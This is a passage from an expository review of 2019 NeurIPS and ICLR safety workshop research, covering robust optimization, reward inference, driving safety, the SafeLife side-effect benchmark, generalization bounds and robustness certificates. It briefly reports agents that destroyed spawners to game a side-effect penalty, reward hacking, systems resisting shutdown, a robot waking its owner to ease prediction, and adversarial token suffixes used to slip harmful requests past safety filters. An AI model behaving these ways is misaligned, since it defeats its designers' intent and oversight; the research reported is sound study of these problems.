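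The order of *P̂* and *P* matters because relative entropy is not symmetric. Most earlier work reversed them, which gives about 21 per cent in this example. The order matters much more if the machine has never failed. The reversed formula rules out any event missing from the sample, so it allows only a failure rate of zero, while the formula of Van Parys and colleagues allows up to 4.9 per cent.

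The optimality result concerns what they call disappointment, when the true expected cost exceeds the predicted one. Suppose the decision-maker requires that, as the number of observations *T* grows, the probability of disappointment fall at least as fast as e^(−*rT*), whatever the true distribution. Many prediction rules would meet this requirement by being extremely pessimistic. Van Parys and colleagues proved that, among those that depend continuously on the observed frequencies, *ĉ* predicts the lowest cost for every decision and every possible dataset.

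The proof uses Sanov's theorem, a classical result which implies that the probability of a distribution *P* producing frequencies like *P̂* falls roughly as e^(−*T*·I(*P̂*, *P*)). Distributions outside the radius would produce the observed data so rarely that the decision-maker can ignore them, but ignoring any inside it would be too risky. Surprisingly, the best rule is a worst-case calculation, even though the requirement is not stated in terms of worst cases. The result also partly addresses the organisers' complaint about excessive caution, because it shows how much caution is needed for a given level of reliability.

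For a finite sample, the proved upper bound on the probability of disappointment is (*T* + 1)^*d* · e^(−*rT*), where *d* is the number of possible outcomes. In the machine example, this bound is above 1, and so useless, after 200 observations, but it drops to 2.8 per cent after 300. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution that the decision will face. It protects against bad luck in the sample, but if the machine moves to a hotter factory, the owner cannot use the theorem to decide how large *r* should be.

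Yet researchers who train language models now use distributionally robust optimization mainly against that kind of change. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kinds they prefer. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) notes that developers usually collect these comparisons once, under controlled conditions, while later users may ask different questions or have different preferences. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) therefore trains against worst-case distributions for short spans of text, within a limited distance measured, for example, by relative entropy. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, also covers versions based on the cost of moving probability from one outcome to another. Using the method this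 way is reasonable, but the proof of optimality does not apply here.

### Imitating someone whose goal is unknown

Kallus and Kuhn assumed that the reward or cost was known, but Scott Niekum of the University of Texas at Austin did not. In *imitation learning*, a robot learns a task from human demonstrations without being told what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. A person who carries a cup slowly across a room may care about not spilling, or may be in no hurry. A robot that guesses wrongly can copy the demonstrations well and still fail in a new room. In the abstract of his talk, *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, Niekum listed three developments: a theory of safe imitation, ways to infer rewards without a model of the environment, and more efficient off-policy evaluation.

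Daniel Brown and Niekum had published such a theory in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their method bounds the *policy loss*, which is how much worse a policy does than the best one under the demonstrator's true reward. It draws many candidate reward functions, favouring those under which the demonstrations make sense. For each candidate, it computes the best achievable score and subtracts the score of the robot's policy to get the loss. If the loss is at most 0.2 for 950 out of 1,000 candidates, then 0.2 is roughly a 95 per cent upper limit, with a small allowance for having drawn only 1,000. Before letting the robot act, its owner can compare this limit with the loss they are willing to accept.

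The calculation was slow because the program had to solve the whole task again for every candidate reward. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), published the same month as the talk, extended the bounds to demonstrations given as images. Comparing demonstrations takes much less computation than solving the task, since the program only has to add up the reward that each candidate assigns to each demonstration and check whether the better one scores higher. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) can therefore infer the reward without a model of the environment and without repeatedly solving the task.

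This problem is the closest of the three to alignment, because the system has to work out what a person wants and how unsure it should be. However, the bound holds only if the demonstrator's real goal resembles one of the candidates and the program models fairly accurately how people's actions reflect their goals. If the person cares about something that the reward functions cannot express, such as the noise the robot makes, all 1,000 candidates may give a high score to a policy that the person would hate.

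### Reachability analysis for driving

Marco Pavone of Stanford University gave an example of safety as avoiding an undesirable situation. His group's robot car predicts several things a nearby driver might do and plans around them, but drivers sometimes do something else. *Backward reachability analysis* starts from collisions and works backwards to find every situation in which the other driver could force one, whatever the car does. As long as the car stays out of those situations, it can avoid a crash even if the prediction was wrong.

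The Stanford controller makes the smallest change to the planned steering that keeps the car safe, whereas a simple safety system would take over near the danger zone and steer as far from the other car as possible. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018) reports tests in which two cars had to swap lanes and the human driver swerved into the robot's path. The robot car still completed the manoeuvre fairly smoothly, while a controller that switched to full avoidance swerved more violently off the road. The Stanford team conceded that absolute safety on a crowded road may be unrealistic, since a car that must be safe from every possible move by every neighbour might have nowhere to go. A later version, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020), leaves pedestrians,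 cyclists and encounters between more than two parties to future work.

### The SafeLife poster

The official NeurIPS page, *Safety and Robustness in Decision-making*, lists about 80 poster presenters but no poster titles. Several of the presenters worked on alignment. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind was known for research on side effects, but it is unclear which project she presented. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, whose name is misspelled on the list, had studied how to combine conflicting information about a reward. He presented that work, later published as *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021), at a different NeurIPS workshop, so his poster here may have covered something else.

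Carroll Wainwright's contribution is certain, because his co-author's website lists it under this workshop. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a test of whether a system causes unnecessary damage while pursuing its goal. The Partnership on AI had released the software nine days before the workshop. In the announcement, *Introducing SafeLife*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) asked how to train an agent to "do what we want it to do but nothing more".

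SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The agent walks around the grid and earns rewards for building patterns in marked places, removing patterns or reaching an exit. Other patterns, coloured green, are not part of its task but are easily ruined, and disturbing one cell can set off changes far away. Some levels also contain "spawners", which keep producing random yellow patterns.

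The software scores side effects by comparing the board after the agent has acted with how it would have looked had the agent done nothing. The score is the least total movement needed to turn one arrangement into the other, as a fraction of the possible damage, so a perfectly safe agent scores zero. Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, first with no safety incentive and then with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. They tested each agent ten times on each of 100 levels.

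| Task | Penalty | Task completed | Damage to green patterns | Change to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| Building, no spawners | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| Building, no spawners | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | – |
| Removal, no spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| Removal, no spawners | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| Removal, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
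| Removal, with spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Removal, with spawners | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On boards without spawners, a moderate penalty reduced the damage by 30 to 40 per cent and lowered performance modestly. Larger penalties made the agents so hesitant that they left most of the building undone. On boards with spawners, the penalty increased the damage. The agent with no penalty scored about 0.1 for yellow patterns, which is just random variation, so it had left them alone. The agent with a penalty of 0.5 changed them almost as much as possible. New yellow cells counted as deviations from the starting state, so the agent learned to destroy the spawners that made them. *SafeLife 1.0* also reports that in a separate navigation task, even a penalty of 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64 to 6.7 per cent without making the agent any safer.

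Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, had warned of such perverse incentives. A household robot penalized for every change from the starting state would have a reason to stop someone from eating a sandwich. They divided the design of a penalty into two choices, which baseline to compare the world with and how to measure departures from it. They favoured comparing each action's results with those of doing nothing at that moment, and measuring how many situations the action puts out of reach. The robot would then be penalized for breaking the plate but not for letting the person eat the sandwich.

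Wainwright and Eckersley thought that such methods needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments like SafeLife. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) made progress within a year with a related penalty, which discourages the agent from changing its ability to achieve an unrelated goal. With only one such goal, the agent avoided many side effects in SafeLife while still completing its task. The result is encouraging, although it comes from a game whose designers had decided which patterns mattered.

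### The ICLR workshop in May

Side effects had a more prominent place at Safe Machine Learning, a workshop Krakovna co-organised seven months earlier at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in New Orleans. The workshop divided the field into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness, and assurance (monitoring and controlling the system). Specification included side effects and *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Assurance included whether a system will resist being switched off if that would reduce its reward. The Vancouver call for papers mentions none of these topics by name.

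In *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, Krakovna (2019) counted 35 accepted papers, of which only five concerned long-term safety or alignment, while 14 were about adversarial examples. One of the five, by David Krueger and colleagues, describes a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. The robot could make the prediction easier by waking the owner early.

The organisers had hoped to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety, and about 100 people attended. Panellists connected the two fields through adversarial examples, since a system that games its reward has in effect found an input that the reward function scores wrongly. They also cautioned that a solution to a near-term problem may not be general enough for alignment. Among other things, they recommended testing alignment in more complex environments, such as by having an agent build new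 structures in the video game Minecraft without touching existing ones. SafeLife's building task is a very similar test in a simpler environment.

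## The workshop on machine learning with guarantees

The workshop met on Saturday 14 December, the last day of the conference. Its organisers were Ben London, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Daniel Roy, Thorsten Joachims, John Shawe-Taylor and Aleksander Madry, a co-author of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. NeurIPS's *Machine Learning with Guarantees* lists four things people may need to know before using a model in government, industry or health care: how accurate it will be, whether its predictions will be fair, whether it will reveal information about individuals, and whether an attacker can fool it.

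Researchers usually cannot calculate these quantities directly. A model's error on future inputs, for instance, depends on inputs that nobody has seen. Researchers instead prove a limit on the quantity and often train the model to make that limit as low as possible. For privacy, they usually prove a limit on how much the trained model can depend on any one person's record.

In *Average Individual Fairness*, Roth (2019) addressed a weakness in the many fairness rules that require equal error rates for groups, such as men and women. Under such a rule, one woman can still receive wrong decisions again and again if the system makes few enough mistakes about other women. Roth considered systems that make many kinds of decision about the same people, and wanted everyone to have about the same error rate, averaged over those decisions. He and his co-authors proved that a model which achieves this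 on a large enough sample will also roughly achieve it for new people and new kinds of decision, provided both come from the same sources as the sample.

The other speakers included Emma Brunskill, on reinforcement learning in education, Mehryar Mohri, on learning theory, and Soheil Feizi, on defences against attack.

### Why the simplest bound fails

A *generalization bound* is a proved upper limit on a model's error on new data, holding with a stated probability. It is easy to obtain for a classifier chosen before anyone looks at the data. The chance that the classifier's measured error on *n* random examples is more than *ε* below its true error is at most e^(−2*nε*²). With 50,000 examples, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true error is at most about half a percentage point above the measured error.

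Training breaks this argument, because the program chooses the classifier after seeing the examples and may pick one that fits them by luck. The simplest remedy is to make the limit hold for every classifier the program could have picked. If there are *N* of them, the chance that at least one is misleading is at most *N* times as large. Setting that chance to *δ* gives

test error ≤ training error + √((ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*).

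A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 32 million bits, so *N* is 2^32,000,000 and ln *N* is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 training examples, dividing this by 100,000 gives 222, and the square root is about 15. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound provides no information about the network's error. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous*. Bringing this one below 1 would require more than 11 million examples, yet networks of this size often do well on test images after training on 50,000.

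The number of parameters also doesn't show whether a network has learned to generalise. A large network can fit its training images perfectly even when their labels are random, by memorising them. The same network trained on the real labels has the same number of parameters and the same training error, but it works on new images. A useful bound has to depend on something that differs between the two trained networks.

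### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") depend on how far training has moved the network from what the analyst expected. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a probability distribution *P* over the possible weights, such as a bell curve around the random starting values. After training, they choose another distribution, *Q*, around the learned weights. The bound applies to a network that draws its weights at random from *Q* for each prediction:

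average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*n*/*δ*)) / 2*n*).

KL is relative entropy, the measure of distance that Kuhn used in distributionally robust optimization. If *P* gives all *N* classifiers equal probability and *Q* contains only one of them, KL equals ln *N*, and the result is almost the same as before. But if the network still works when noise disturbs its weights, *Q* can be wide and overlap more with *P*, which makes KL much smaller. With 50,000 examples, lowering KL from 22 million to 5,000 would reduce the gap from 15 to 0.22.

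In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) searched for the distribution *Q* over network weights that gave the lowest bound. The resulting bounds were meaningful for networks with millions of parameters trained on only tens of thousands of examples. A similar calculation in 2001 had used a network with two hidden units. However, the guarantee covers a network whose weights are drawn at random from *Q*, rather than the one the developer trained.

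### Nagarajan and Kolter on uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that refining such bounds might never fully explain why large networks work. The paper won the conference's Outstanding New Directions award. *Uniform convergence* is the technique behind the counting bound and most of its successors. The analyst picks a set *H* of classifiers and finds the smallest *ε* for which

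Pr[ |test error(*h*) − training error(*h*)| ≤ *ε* for every *h* in *H* ] ≥ 1 − *δ*.

The limit then holds for whichever classifier in *H* training produces. A smaller *H* gives a lower limit, so researchers had been restricting *H* to classifiers that training was likely to find, typically those with weights close to their starting values. At the workshop, Mohri (2019) discussed sets that depend on the training data (*Learning with Sample-Dependent Hypothesis Sets*).

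Nagarajan and Kolter first examined how existing bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until each network classified 99 per cent of its training images correctly by a wide margin. With ten times as many examples, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but two leading bounds rose almost fivefold. Fitting the extra examples had moved the weights further from their starting values, and the bounds increase with that distance. These networks were trained on one example at a time; the problem was less severe with larger batches.

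One possible explanation was that a network's output has large bumps around the training examples even though the boundary between classes is simple. In *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan reports no strong evidence for this and attributes the problem to uniform convergence itself.

The pair constructed a simple classification problem to prove that uniform convergence can fail. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which always indicate the correct class, and *D* noise coordinates, which are random and unrelated to the class. The classifier takes a weighted sum of the coordinates and uses its sign as the answer. Training adds each example's coordinates, multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, to the weights. This gives the right weights for the signal, while the noise weights become a sum of the random noise in the training examples.

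In their setting, the signal always contributes 4 towards the correct answer. On a new input, the noise contributes a random amount with mean zero and a typical size of 32√(*m*/*D*), where *m* is the number of training examples and *D* is the number of noise coordinates. With 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates, that size is about 1, so the classifier gets fewer than one new input in 10,000 wrong. On a training example, the noise weights include that example's own noise, which adds about 32 to the correct side, for a total of about 36. If someone reverses the sign of all the noise in the training set but keeps the signals and labels, the noise contributes about −32, the total is about −28, and the same classifier gets every example wrong.

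The reversed dataset is as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small share *δ* of unlucky datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. Each classifier has its own bad dataset, which is also an ordinary training set for some other classifier. So whichever datasets the analyst excludes, at least one training set remains along with its reversed version. The classifier trained on that set has an error of 1 on the reversed version but close to zero on new data, so the bound must be close to 1.

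Nagarajan and Kolter proved this for the tightest possible bound of this kind, in which *H* contains only the classifiers that training produces. All of them have a tiny test error. A smaller *H* would leave out classifiers that the bound is supposed to cover, so no other choice of *H* can help.

They then tested whether a neural network trained in the usual way has the same problem. The task was to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on *m* points, with *m* between about 4,000 and 65,000, and its test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*m*. Next they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which gave a dataset as likely as the original. The network misclassified all of it, even with about 60,000 points. Its boundary lay between the spheres for most new points, but bent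 around each training point far enough to mislabel the nearest point on the other sphere.

The argument depends on the bound being *two-sided*, limiting the gap in both directions. The classifier looks worse than it is on the reversed dataset, but users need protection from the opposite error. The argument would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but existing techniques do not readily provide one. Even PAC-Bayes bounds, which researchers usually state in one direction, are nearly vacuous in these examples. Nagarajan and Kolter also accept that uniform convergence may work when training includes an explicit penalty on large weights.

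They conjecture that, for deep networks in general, training finds a simple overall boundary with many microscopic fluctuations around the training data. Adding noise to a network or compressing it may remove these fluctuations, which would explain why Dziugaite and Roy obtained a meaningful bound for a noisy network but not for the original.

### The reply by Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy

Dziugaite and Roy replied the same month, with Jeffrey Negrea. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accepted that the technique fails when applied directly to classifiers like these. They proposed applying it to a similar *surrogate* predictor *s*, and splitting the gap for the real predictor *h* into three parts:

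test(*h*) − train(*h*) = [test(*h*) − test(*s*)] + [test(*s*) − train(*s*)] + [train(*s*) − train(*h*)].

A good surrogate fits the training data somewhat worse but belongs to a set for which uniform convergence works. Uniform convergence then bounds the middle part, and other methods handle the rest.

Their first example is linear regression with more weights than data points, where the learned predictor fits even the random errors in the training labels. They proved that no set likely to contain this predictor has a uniform convergence bound that shrinks to zero as the data grow. Their surrogate is the predictor the same method would have learned from labels without the errors, and its bound does shrink to zero under certain conditions on the inputs. For a problem modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, they built the surrogate by retraining on data they had partly redrawn at random, and discarding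 a few bits of information about the original data was enough to make the bound shrink there too.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Nagarajan and Kolter had already observed that setting their linear classifier's noise weights to zero gives it a good bound. They objected that this does not explain the success of the original classifier, and Negrea and colleagues agree that uniform convergence explains only part of it. The surrogate in the regression example helps explain why a model generalizes, but it is purely theoretical and does not give users a number they can rely on, since anyone with real data has only the labels with errors.

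### Randomized smoothing

A *robustness certificate* proves that no perturbation of a particular input within a stated distance changes the classifier's answer, whereas a generalization bound limits a model's average error on ordinary inputs. Adversarial training provides no such proof, and stronger attacks had broken most other defences that relied only on testing. Earlier ways of proving robustness were too slow or too conservative for large networks.

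*Randomized smoothing* works with a network of any size. The program makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority vote. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter derived the exact guarantee in *Certified adversarial robustness via randomized smoothing* (2019). If the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the most common class has probability *p*_A and the runner-up has probability *p*_B, the vote cannot change within a radius of

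*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The guarantee holds because a small shift in the input moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The worst case is a flat boundary directly across the attacker's path. If 90 per cent of the copies are on the correct side, this boundary is 1.28 standard deviations away, which is again 0.64, and moving the input that far produces a tied vote.

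Nobody can calculate the two probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates them from the votes and uses cautious values. Certifying a large radius therefore takes many copies. Suppose all the copies agree, and the owner accepts a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate. With noise of 0.5, a thousand copies can certify a radius of about 1.2, while 100,000 copies extend it only to 1.9.

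At the main conference, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, improved the network that does the voting. They searched for perturbations that fool the average of the votes, then trained the network on noisy copies of the perturbed images. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the network on its own, gave noticeably smaller certified radii. On ImageNet, their classifier was provably correct for 56 per cent of images at a radius of 127/255, or about 0.5, compared with 49 per cent before. They tested only 500 ImageNet images, so seven points is about 35 images, but they also found improvements at every other radius and on the full CIFAR-10 test set:

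| Radius, CIFAR-10 | Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter | Salman and colleagues | Salman and colleagues, with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 29% | 29% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 18% |

The extra data, ImageNet pictures and the unlabelled images that Carmon and colleagues had collected, helped only at small radii. The certificates hold for any voting network, so they are not weakened even though adversarial training is a heuristic.

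A radius of 0.64 allows only small changes to an image. It is measured on the same scale that Ilyas and colleagues used, so an attacker who alters every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image equally can move each by only about 3 steps out of 255. In a typical ImageNet picture, which has about 150,000 values, the limit is less than half a step. Fog, rotation or a different camera angle usually changes an image far more. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a classifier that labels every image "cat" has an unlimited radius. It applies to one input at a time, so each new photograph needs its own set of noisy copies.

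Some researchers have designed certificates for other kinds of change. Feizi (2019) spoke on this subject at the workshop in *Certifiable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, and the abstract of Feizi's talk at the University of Maryland describes two methods developed with Alex Levine and Sahil Singla. One adapts smoothing to attacks that move brightness between pixels. For example, shifting an image sideways by one pixel can change many values greatly while moving the brightness only a short distance. The other limits the network's curvature, or how sharply its response can bend, during training, which lets the program calculate a safe distance to the boundary.

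### Bounds and certificates for large models

Bounds for language models again depend on the size of the model, but now measured in bits after compression. Reducing the gap to 0.1 in the example with 50,000 training examples would require describing the network in about 1,400 bits instead of 32 million. Language models have far more training data, so they can use longer descriptions. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first meaningful bounds for such models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. Larger models compressed better and had better bounds, whereas bounds based on the number of parameters would get worse as models grow.

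The compression was so severe that the models wrote poor text. The bounds also depended on the number of documents, which can count as independent examples, unlike the words within them. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) used mathematics that allows each token to depend on those before it. Training sets contain many more tokens than documents, so milder compression was enough to produce meaningful bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and writes good text. These bounds limit how badly the model predicts the next token in text like its training data, but a model that predicts well may still give false or harmful answers.

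Like Dziugaite and Roy's noise, compression changes the network, so the guarantee applies to the altered model rather than the original. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) addresses this with bounds for the trained networks themselves.

Certificates for images have improved with better noise removal. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the ImageNet result at a radius of 0.5 to 71 per cent by having an image generator clean the noisy copies before an ordinary classifier labelled them. Language models need a different method, because there is no direct equivalent of adding slight noise to a word. In 2023 Aounon Kumar, Feizi and colleagues proposed one for attacks that append a string of tokens to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. Their program removes tokens from the end one at a time, up to a set number, and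 runs the filter on every version. One of the shortened versions is the original request, so if the filter flags that request, it also catches the attack. The guarantee does not cover attacks that reword the request.
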